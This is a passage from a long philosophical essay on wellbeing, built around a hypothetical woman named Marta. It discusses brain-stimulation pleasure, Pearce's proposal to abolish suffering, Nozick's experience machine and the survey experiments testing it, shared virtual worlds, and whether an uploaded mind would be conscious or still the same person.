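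These studies would be a poorer guide to the lives of children born into a world without necessary work, because everyone in them grew up expecting to work. Many also learned from their jobs how to organise a day or keep a promise to a colleague. Children who had never needed to work would not miss a job or feel ashamed of not having one, but they would have to learn those habits some other way.

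## Pleasure by brain stimulation and life in an experience machine

Pleasure was the most basic of Bostrom's replacements for necessary work. The engineers of Marta's designed world could supply it through food, music and company, or produce it directly in her brain, whatever was happening around her. A hedonist has no reason to prefer one method if both feel equally good. Many other people suspect that a good feeling is worth less when nothing good has caused it.

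### Wanting without liking

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to receive a small current. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed repeatedly. In later experiments, rats pressed thousands of times an hour, crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, or kept pressing instead of eating until they starved. Many scientists concluded that the current must feel wonderful.

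The neuroscientist Kent Berridge questioned this by separating wanting from liking. Wanting makes an animal seek a reward, and liking is the pleasure of getting it. Someone eating crisps during a film may want the last handful as much as the first but hardly enjoy it. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues had assumed the two always went together.

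Rats can't describe their pleasure, so Berridge's team watched their faces. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. The team destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and most researchers then thought it produced pleasure. The rats stopped looking for food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar on their tongues. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat more, but the rats showed no more sign of enjoying the taste.

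Later work supports this. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that raising rats' dopamine makes them run faster towards sweet food and work harder for it, but that changing dopamine does not reliably change liking in animals or people. However, lip-licking measures only the pleasure of taste, and an electrode may activate several circuits at once. Olds and Milner's rats may also have felt some pleasure, but their lever-pressing does not prove it.

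Some early human patients described something close to wanting without liking. In 1963, the New Orleans psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a man who frantically pressed one button because he felt he was building up to an orgasm that never came. In 1986, doctors described a woman whose electrode for chronic pain also aroused her sexually. She turned it up all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. The arousal often came with anxiety, and she sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device from her.

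Other patients did report pleasure. One of Heath's, known as B-19, pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, described feelings of warmth and goodwill, and protested when the staff took the device away. Heath was using the electrodes to try to change the man's sexual orientation from homosexual to heterosexual. This was unethical, and it gave the patient reasons to say what Heath hoped to hear.

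A hedonist should therefore be as wary of these devices as anyone else, because a life full of wanting may contain little pleasure. Desire theorists face a different problem, because a device that creates an urge and then satisfies it works much like Parfit's drug, which hardly anyone thinks would improve a life. Marta's engineers couldn't tell whether a device made her life better by counting how often she went back to it.

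### A patient who asked for more voltage

Modern deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes and a battery under the skin of the chest. In 2012, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a 33-year-old German man who had received it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. After a battery change, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

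At 1 volt the patient's happiness was 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy began to feel out of control and his anxiety jumped to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage to make him a little happier.

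Synofzik refused to raise the voltage. The lower setting already controlled the man's symptoms, so a higher one would not have treated anything. Constant euphoria could turn into mania and damage his judgement. Synofzik also thought that a person's mood needs to be able to rise and fall, so that good events can still feel good. A higher voltage would also have drained the battery faster and brought forward the next operation.

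Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* asks whether doctors or the patient should decide the level of stimulation. Synofzik and colleagues argued that a patient's wish does not oblige doctors to go beyond treatment. But they found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier. They opposed doing so at the time because nobody had shown lasting benefits, the possible harms were severe, and the procedure was expensive.

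The patient's ratings suggest that he felt real pleasure, not just a drive to seek more current. Still, his request is weak evidence that he would have lived better at 4 volts. He had just experienced a 10, so an ordinary mood may have seemed poor by comparison, as ordinary pleasures apparently did to Brickman's lottery winners. A few weeks at the higher setting, with someone checking his sleep, spending and work, would have been more informative than one afternoon of ratings, but would also have put him at risk.

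### An unusually calm woman

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, seems to have been born with the freedom from anxiety that Synofzik's patient briefly felt. Doctors noticed her in her mid-sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traces her condition to two genetic variants. One is fairly common and weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural cannabis-like substance. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA. Her blood contains unusually high levels of anandamide.

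She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She also had a career, a marriage and children, so a person can be calm and cheerful by default and still live an ordinary life. But because she is insensitive to pain, she has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled it, and one of her hips had badly degenerated before anyone noticed. She is also forgetful, which may be another effect of her anandamide.

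Cameron's case alone cannot show how such a life usually goes. Researchers found her because she had reached her sixties healthy enough for surgery. They would never have found someone with the same variants who died young from an unnoticed injury. Her score of zero on an anxiety questionnaire means that she had no symptoms, not that she felt more joy than other people. Her upbringing or other genes may also explain some of her good mood.

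Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, found that the deletion reduces the activity of the FAAH gene. But more than 1,000 other genes also had unusual levels of activity in Cameron's cells, including some involved in mood and wound healing, so copying only the change to FAAH might not copy her temperament.

### Raising everyone's baseline

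The British philosopher David Pearce wants everyone to have a baseline at least as high as Cameron's. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using genetic engineering and drugs to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. He wants people to keep having better and worse moods rather than uniform bliss, but with even the worst moods better than the best that most people know today.

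Suppose Marta's mood now ranges from −10 on her worst days to +10 on her best. Under Pearce's proposal, it might range from +70 to +100. A quarrel with her sister would lower it from +90 to +75, so she would still have a reason to make up. This answers Synofzik's worry that permanent euphoria would keep people from feeling better when good things happen.

Pain and fear also protect people, and critics doubt that a slightly less blissful feeling would protect them equally well. Cameron's burns and damaged hip suggest the critics are right about physical pain. Pearce replies that technology could provide the warning instead, as a smoke alarm does. That might work for burns, but it is harder to imagine an alarm that would warn Marta about a bad marriage.

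Grief raises a different problem. If Marta's mood fell to 70 when her sister died, she would still feel better than anyone alive today. Many people would find this horrifying, because they think the death of someone you love ought to hurt. A hedonist can answer that Marta could miss her sister, speak at the funeral and look after her nieces without agony. If the objection still holds, it must be because feelings can be appropriate or inappropriate to events, which hedonism doesn't take into account.

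Some critics worry that happy people would put up with bad conditions, and that a government might find it cheaper to improve moods than wages. Pearce thinks that low mood makes people passive and that cheerful people are more likely to act. Marienthal's impoverished residents became resigned, which gives his reply some support, but nobody knows how people who could not feel miserable would respond to injustice.

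The practical obstacles are large. Thousands of genetic variants influence mood, most of them very slightly. A Pfizer drug blocked the enzyme FAAH almost completely but failed to relieve arthritis pain. A similar drug killed one volunteer in a French trial in 2016, probably because it also acted on other enzymes. Parents would also be choosing a temperament for children who could not consent, though children don't consent to their genes now either.

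### An argument against hedonism

Pearce's happier people would still have real friends, jobs and quarrels. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined giving up all of these. Scientists could stimulate Marta's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose her experiences from a large library and, once inside, believe they were real. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside. In a 1989 version, she would enter for the rest of her life.

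Philosophers have used the case to argue against hedonism as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, only how Marta's life feels to her affects how well it goes for her.
2. A life in the machine could feel better to her than her real life.
3. If hedonism is true, she could therefore be better off in the machine.
4. She would not be better off in the machine.
5. Hedonism is therefore false.

Step 1 follows from what hedonism means, and step 2 is part of the story. Almost all the dispute is about step 4. Its usual support is that most people say they would not plug in, but a popular preference can be mistaken, so it does not prove what is good for anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people refuse because contact with reality is good for them in itself. If something else explains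 the refusals better, step 4 loses its support.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. People want to do things, not just feel as though they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine confines people to a world that other people have made, with nothing deeper to discover.

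Nozick also gives an example without the tank and electrodes. He asks whether we would want our children to have happy lives built on deceptions they never discovered. Their friends would praise their art but laugh at it in private, and their partners would be secretly unfaithful. Most parents would not want this, even if it guaranteed happiness. A person who enjoys being loved wants the love to be real, and enjoys it because she thinks it is.

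Desire theorists can agree that most people would be worse off in the machine, since most people want real friends and real achievements. But they must also say that the machine would benefit the minority who want to plug in. Nozick rejected this explanation. He thought a connection to reality is valuable whether or not people want it, a view closer to an objective list theory.

### Testing the intuition

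In surveys, large majorities say they would not enter the experience machine. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question in 2020 said they would refuse, and 13% said they would enter. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the original story to 79 New Zealand students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

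Their reasons were often irrelevant. About a third of the students who refused had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which may be a good reason to stay but doesn't concern Marta's own wellbeing. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or added to the story, compared with 39% of other people.

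Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap it for the other. Without this bias, about half should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did. Marta might similarly turn down the machine because her real life is the one she already has.

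Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, then asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results.

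Weijers instead asked students to advise a stranger called Boris. Someone has been switching Boris between reality and a machine without his knowledge. He has spent half his life in each, had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one or the other for good. Neither option is his status quo, and the students were not choosing for themselves.

| The choice | Chose the machine |
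|---|---|
| Enter the machine or stay in reality (Weijers) | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for an unknown real life (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Which life is best for Boris (Weijers) | 55% |

The prison result is quoted most often, but it is the least informative because someone who valued reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a lifetime in jail. The Monaco version is more revealing because it seems to offer both reality and a very comfortable life. A hedonist and someone who cares about reality should both want to go, yet half the students stayed. But each version had only 24 students, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

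De Brigard thinks they stayed because they preferred the life they knew. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that they would also have lost everyone they knew, which is a rational thing to mind. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. In another group of 101, who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. This second group would never meet the real people again whether or not they accepted, but the machine would provide convincing copies.

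The same slides show that status quo bias explains less of the change than its fame suggests. Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between the original story and the Boris version. Removing distractions such as possible breakdowns accounted for about 16 of these points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and making the stranger's past half real and half virtual for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, but even then the bias would account for little more than half of the change.

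In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them similarly pleasant experiences. People may find a pill less frightening than a tank. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill tests a different question, because someone who takes it still sees her real friends and does her real job. The pill is closer to Pearce's proposal than to the machine.

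### What is left of the argument

The experiments undermine the claim that the machine decisively refutes hedonism, because people no longer overwhelmingly choose reality once researchers remove some of the distractions. But the results are also a problem for hedonism. If only pleasure mattered, the machine would clearly be better for Boris, yet 45% of the students advised him to give up his most enjoyable life for a real one.

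In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) argues that even the other 55% may not be hedonists. They may think reality is good for Boris but outweighed by so much extra pleasure. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy. This time 73 of 81 people chose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

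A hedonist should have said that it made no difference which life Boris chose, but the survey did not offer that answer. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting they would have picked that answer. A better objection is that choosing the real life in this version involved giving up no happiness. If Marta were 95% sure that hedonism was true, she should still choose the real life, because it had a 5% chance of being better and no chance of being worse. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much happiness for it.

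The answers suggest that people care about pleasure, reality and the people they love, and will trade one for another. A hedonist can say that they are wrong to care about anything but pleasure, but that claim needs its own argument. A more practical lesson for Marta is to check how she would choose if she were already inside the machine.

People seem to care about what they experience as well as how pleasant it is. In 2021, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. Some may have imagined it would be boring or disgusting, although they were told it would be pure pleasure.

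### Virtual worlds that people share

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real. A virtual tree is a pattern of data in a computer. It exists, has effects such as blocking a path, and is still there when nobody is looking at it. It is not a biological tree, but other things in a virtual world can be fully genuine, including conversations and friendships. On this view, someone who knows she is in a virtual world need not be under any illusion.

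Nozick noticed the question of whether the machine's experiences might make up a real world, but set it aside. Even if Chalmers is right, the objections to the original machine would remain. If the great novel Marta seems to write is a real digital object, she still has not written it, because the machine's programmers arranged for it to appear. She also falsely believes that her friends there have minds. Whether she makes her own choices and has real company matters more here than what the objects are made of.

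| | Original machine (1974) | Shared machine (1989) | Shared virtual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know it is virtual? | No | No | Yes |
| Are the other people real? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she make her own choices? | Only between sessions | No | Yes |
| Can she leave? | Every two years | No | Yes |

In Nozick's 1989 version, everyone receives a coordinated part of the same illusion. He thought this was less objectionable than being alone in an illusion, but he still objected to it. Most of the original criticisms would not apply to a virtual world that Marta entered knowingly and where her own actions had consequences for real people. She could be brave or kind there, and could write her own novel.

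The complaint about a man-made reality would remain, and it applies equally to Marta's third offer, even if every wall and tree in that world is physical. Chalmers replies that many people already live good lives in cities, which are largely artificial. But a city dweller can still study the stars or catch a cold that nobody designed. The engineers could meet part of this objection by leaving some of Marta's world outside their control.

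Mats Steen, a Norwegian with a muscle-wasting disease, came close to living in a virtual world. He spent many thousands of hours playing the online game *World of Warcraft* before he died in 2014, aged 25. His parents believed, with regret, that he had been lonely and had never had friends or made a difference to anyone. When they announced his death on his blog, they received messages from players across Europe whom he had comforted, advised and flirted with. He had helped one mother connect with her autistic son. Several of the players came to his funeral.

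Steen's case counts against the idea that a life spent largely in a virtual world must lack real relationships, but it doesn't show that such a life suits most people. He could do much less outside the game than a healthy person could, and many others who play for that long miss out on friends and work they might have had. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) cites the virtual world Second Life as another place where people find meaning. However, its users choose to be there, and those who find no meaning in it leave.

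### Weeks in a headset and years online

Most research on virtual reality involves short sessions. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the benefit of feeling present in a virtual place depends on what people do there. It also reports that people tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality.

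Longer use has been uncomfortable so far. In a 2022 study by Verena Biener and colleagues, 16 people did their normal work in a headset for a five-day week of eight-hour days, and for another week at an ordinary desk. The headset week was worse on most measures, including frustration, anxiety and eye strain. Two more people had dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea or anxiety. Those who stayed seemed to get over some of their early discomfort. Heavy headsets and blurred text probably caused much of the trouble, so the results reflect the equipment of the time more than virtual life.

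Being with other people may make repeated visits more enjoyable. Eugy Han and colleagues reported in 2023 that university students who met in small groups in virtual reality over several weeks tended to enjoy it more and feel more present as time went on. The serenity of people who floated repeatedly in tanks did not rise in this way. But the students spent only about half an hour in virtual reality each week, as part of a course they had chosen.

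Video games provide evidence from far more people. In 2022, Matti Vuorre and colleagues combined surveys of nearly 39,000 players with publishers' records of their playing time. Over six weeks, playing more or less had almost no effect on players' wellbeing. People who played because they wanted to play felt better than those who felt they had to. Few of them played all day, and people whose lives the games had ruined may not have answered the surveys.

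No study has followed people who lived mainly in a headset for years, and current equipment makes such a study unlikely. Even with a perfect headset, Marta would still need food, exercise and medical care, and neglecting them would harm her health however good her virtual life was.

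## Uploading a mind to a computer

Marta's second offer is to be uploaded to a computer, which would do away with her body and its needs. Uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, means copying the working organisation of a brain into a computer with the aim of running the mind there. Nobody has uploaded a person, or even a fly. Whether it would be good for Marta depends on three questions, which can have different answers: whether the upload would be conscious, whether it would be her, and whether its life would go well.

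### How far the technology has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model trained on someone's diary to show how imitating a person differs from emulating their brain. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the brain processes that lead the person to answer. To emulate Marta, engineers would have to preserve her brain, scan it, model how its cells behave and run the model.

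Preservation already works fairly well for large brains. Future Timeline (2026) reports that a team associated with the company Nectome preserved whole pig brains and kept the neurons and synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, in good condition. The method fixes the tissue with chemicals before cooling it, so the brain stops working, and nobody has recovered a memory from a brain preserved this way. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) instead cooled mouse brains without letting ice form. Part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, briefly worked again.

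Whether a preserved brain still contains its owner's memories depends on how brains store them. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, 70.5% of the neuroscientists who responded said long-term memories are stored in stable structures, such as the pattern of connections between neurons. If they are right, preserving those structures should preserve the memories.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. AI then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the latest complete map in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central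 nervous system*. The largest human sample is a cubic millimetre, or about 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping Marta's at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion. Most of the money has gone on correcting mistakes in the maps. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse of up to $300 million for imaging and at least $7 billion for corrections. Better AI has since brought the two costs much closer together.

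Modelling is harder to speed up. A wiring map shows how many connections two neurons share, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that it omits the strength and speed of each connection and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Researchers can measure some of this in living brains, but nobody has yet recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. The summary of the emulation report therefore describes data as a bigger barrier than computers or algorithms. By its estimate, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and a project to emulate human brains is about a decade away or more.

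### The fly that walked

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest project, in which the company joined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body. When the fly touches virtual sugar, the program activates the model's taste neurons. It calculates 15 milliseconds of brain activity, reads the output of a few chosen neurons, and turns it into commands such as "go forward" or "feed". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the fly forms no memories.

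The virtual body already has a program for walking, so the brain model does not compute how to move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script, such as "if there is dust, groom", could have produced much the same video. A team led by the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton made a similar point by connecting a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. After they trained a separate network to translate between the two, the fly walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceding that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

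The worm experiment has its own weaknesses. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* noted that Brunton's team had not tried a randomly wired brain for comparison. They also said that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's neurons may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. But the experiment does show that lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy, so a virtual Marta who chatted charmingly with her sister might contain very little of Marta.

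"Digital twins" of human brains are further still from uploading. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. Such a twin might one day predict how Marta's brain would respond to a drug. But because each point in a scan covers thousands of neurons, the twin would not contain her individual neurons or the connections between them.

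### Whether an upload would be conscious

If Marta's upload felt nothing, hedonism implies that nothing could be good or bad for it. A desire theorist might say that a machine without feelings could still do well by achieving its goals, but Marta would be very unlikely to accept the offer if she knew her upload would feel nothing.

Chalmers's best-known argument that an upload could be conscious dates from 1995. Suppose surgeons replace one of Marta's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of her brain is unaffected, so she talks and acts as before. The surgeons then replace her other neurons one by one until her whole brain is made of chips. If she is no longer conscious at the end, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded.

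If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended all of it. If it faded, then at some stage she would feel only a trace of a toothache while sincerely calling it agony, even though her reasoning was intact. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

People can be very wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain are blind but insist that they can see. But their brains no longer work normally, whereas Marta's would do everything it did before. The argument also assumes that a chip can do whatever a neuron does, including growing new connections and responding to hormones. If it can't, her behaviour might change long before the last replacement.

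The philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a model of a brain might similarly describe a mind without having one. Defenders of uploading reply that a model of a calculator really does add, so the dispute is about whether a model of a brain would really feel or only represent feeling.

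The replacement argument doesn't fully answer Searle, because Marta's chips would physically signal to one another as her neurons did, whereas an ordinary computer would store her neurons as numbers and update them in turn. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, describes a disagreement about whether this difference matters. Some researchers think it would be enough to reproduce what each relevant part of the brain does with its inputs. Others think the parts must affect one another physically as they do in a brain, which might require specially built hardware. If the second group is right, whether Marta felt anything could depend on which kind of computer she chose.

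Asking the upload whether it was conscious would not help. An accurate emulation of Marta would say that it was conscious because Marta would, and it would rate its life out of 10 whether or not it felt any satisfaction. When internet users made virtual flies play video games in September 2026, some people worried that the flies were being tortured. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. That seems reasonable for models that leave out so much, but it would be harder to be confident that a detailed model of a human brain was not conscious.

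### Whether the upload would be Marta

Scanning would destroy Marta's brain, so she would die if the upload were someone else. Philosophers have three main views of what it takes for a person to survive.

On the psychological view, a person survives through psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link her to someone in the future. In Parfit's version, the chains must also not branch to two people at once. On the biological view, a person is a living human animal and survives as long as that animal does. On the further-fact view, identity depends on a fact beyond those about body and mind, such as the presence of a soul, so whether a person has survived always has a definite answer, even if nobody can discover it.

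In *Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes three ways of uploading a person: destroying the brain as it is scanned, replacing it gradually, and copying it without harming the original. Theories of personal identity differ on which of these the person would survive.

| View | Destructive upload | Gradual replacement | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (Parfit's version) | Marta survives | Marta survives | The chain branches, so neither is Marta |
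| Biological | Marta dies | She may survive with an artificial brain while her body lives | Only the woman left behind is Marta |
| Further-fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | At most one is Marta |

On the psychological view, Marta would sit up after a harmless scan, feeling normal, but would no longer be Marta because a computer in the next room was running a copy of her mind, which is a very odd result. A defender could say that the woman with the original brain has the better claim to be Marta. But if the original brain matters that much, it is less clear why the upload would be Marta when the brain is gone.

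The biological view avoids this problem but has trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons moved Marta's brain into another body, most people would say she had gone with it, but many defenders of the biological view say she would have stayed behind, without her brain.

The difficulty with the further-fact view is that nobody can observe the extra fact. Gäb holds a related view in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, arguing that people know which experiences are their own without knowing what makes them so. The upload would remember Marta's childhood and feel certain of being her, but no existing theory could establish whether her point of view had continued.

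In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% that it would be survival.

### Two arguments about the same procedure

Chalmers gives an argument for each side. Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) presents both using a man called Dave, but they apply equally well to Marta.

The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that copies Marta's mind and leaves her unharmed. It is natural to say that she is still the woman in the chair and that the mind in the computer is someone new. Killing her afterwards would not turn the new mind into Marta. A destructive upload has the same result as copying her and then killing her, so she would not survive it either.

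The optimistic argument starts with gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced 1% of Marta's brain each month, she would presumably still be Marta after each of the 100 months. The speed should not matter, so she should still be Marta if they did it in hours, in minutes or all at once. Replacing the whole brain at once looks just like a destructive upload, so on this argument Marta would survive that too.

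Goldwater accepts that a person might survive gradual replacement but denies that it is a form of uploading. Gradual replacement changes the parts of one object, whereas uploading sends information to another. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is likewise not a way of faxing it. Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, also defends a middle position, on which people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Weber attributes the difference to how a person's earlier states cause the later ones.

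Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more doubtful. They argued in 2012 that, however slowly an upload proceeded, there would be a dramatic moment when the computer assembled the data and a new mind began. Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood his scenario, in which surgeons replace neurons one at a time and no such moment occurs. His reply works for chips inside Marta's head, but not for data sent to a computer elsewhere. Schneider has also pointed out that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space, while an upload would seem to jump from a skull to a machine.

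Marta seems more likely to survive slow replacement than copying, but slow replacement is the procedure that current research does least to develop. Existing projects slice up dead brains, and nobody can replace even a small part of a human brain with chips that do the same job.

### People as novels

Goldwater also argues that only an abstract object can be uploaded. A novel is abstract because every copy is the same novel, so a novelist whose manuscript burns has lost little if other copies exist. A painting is one particular object, and a photograph of it would not console a painter who lost the original. If Marta can be uploaded, she must be more like a novel than a painting, and there could be many instances of her, just as a book has many copies. According to Goldwater, the leading theories of identity, including versions of the psychological view, all treat a person as one particular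 thing.

This is hard to reconcile with common beliefs about wellbeing. Torturing one copy of Marta would hurt somebody, even though burning one copy of a novel doesn't harm the novel. If one copy of Marta were happy and another miserable, it would also be strange to say that a single Marta was both at once. Even if her pattern can exist in many places, wellbeing seems to belong to each individual mind.

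### Parfit's claim and the transhumanist's dilemma

Perhaps Marta should not care so much whether the upload would be her. Parfit thought that identity is not what matters, and a double upload illustrates why. Suppose a destructive scan puts Marta's mind on one computer. On the psychological view, she survives. If the engineers also run a copy on a second computer, her psychological continuity branches and she doesn't survive, although the first mind is exactly as it would have been without the second. Parfit asked of a similar case, "how can a double success be a failure?" On his view, Marta should care about psychological continuity rather than identity, although less than people usually care about their own survival.

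Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, need two incompatible theories to defend uploading. They usually say that uploading would let people escape death. That gives Marta a strong reason to upload only if her own survival matters deeply, which Parfit thought made sense only on the further-fact view. But to show that she would survive, transhumanists usually appeal to the psychological view.

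The philosopher Ernest Sosa rejected Parfit's reasoning. If someone who loves cubes learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces, she should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that survival is just unbranched continuity could start valuing unbranched continuity. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably stop valuing it when she learns it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison is better depends on whether people value survival because they think it is something deeper than continuity.

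David Lewis tried to keep both the claim that a person survives duplication and the claim that survival matters. On his theory, if a scan is going to produce two uploads, two people have shared one body all along, and both survive. Parfit found a case that this theory does not cover. If someone destroys the second computer, one of the two people dies. The mind still running on the first computer is not her, but it is continuous with hers, and she can be glad that it exists.

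Weir's dilemma weakens the claim that uploading is an escape from death, but it doesn't show that Marta should stay in her body. If the psychological view is true, her ordinary survival until tomorrow also consists only of continuity, so she has no deeper kind of survival to lose and should compare how much continuity each option would preserve. Weir thinks anyone who values continuity should prefer cautious changes to radical ones, which would favour an upload that stayed close to the original Marta.

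Gäb's advice to upload, if that were possible, is for a dying patient with nothing to lose. Marta is sixty and healthy, so she could lose decades of life. Whether a chance of survival is worth that risk is a separate question.

### What an upload would inherit

Suppose the upload is conscious and is Marta. There is no evidence from real uploads, but an accurate upload would start with her personality, relationships and habits.

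Marta's temperament might be hard to copy. Jo Cameron's unusual calm seems to come partly from high levels of a chemical in her body, not only from her brain's wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current models largely leave out the chemical signals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. A copy of Marta's wiring without these signals might have her memories but different moods. She might also need convincing feedback from a simulated body to feel as she did before.

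Marta would still love her sister, but whether that made Marta happy would depend partly on what her sister believed. A sister who took the biological view might hold a funeral and refuse to answer calls from the computer. Mats Steen had real friendships through a screen, but the other players had got to know him that way, while Marta's family would have to accept the change.

If Marta was easily bored before the upload, she would be easily bored afterwards. The engineers might be able to change that, but a large enough change would raise Williams's question of whether she could look forward to the resulting life as her own.

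An upload that could not learn, like Eon's fly, would be much worse off. Marta would recognise her sister but forget each conversation soon after it ended. She could enjoy *Hamlet* every evening without tiring of it, but could never make a new friend or finish a long project. Her life might contain plenty of pleasure, but someone who holds an objective list theory of wellbeing would think it had lost a great deal.

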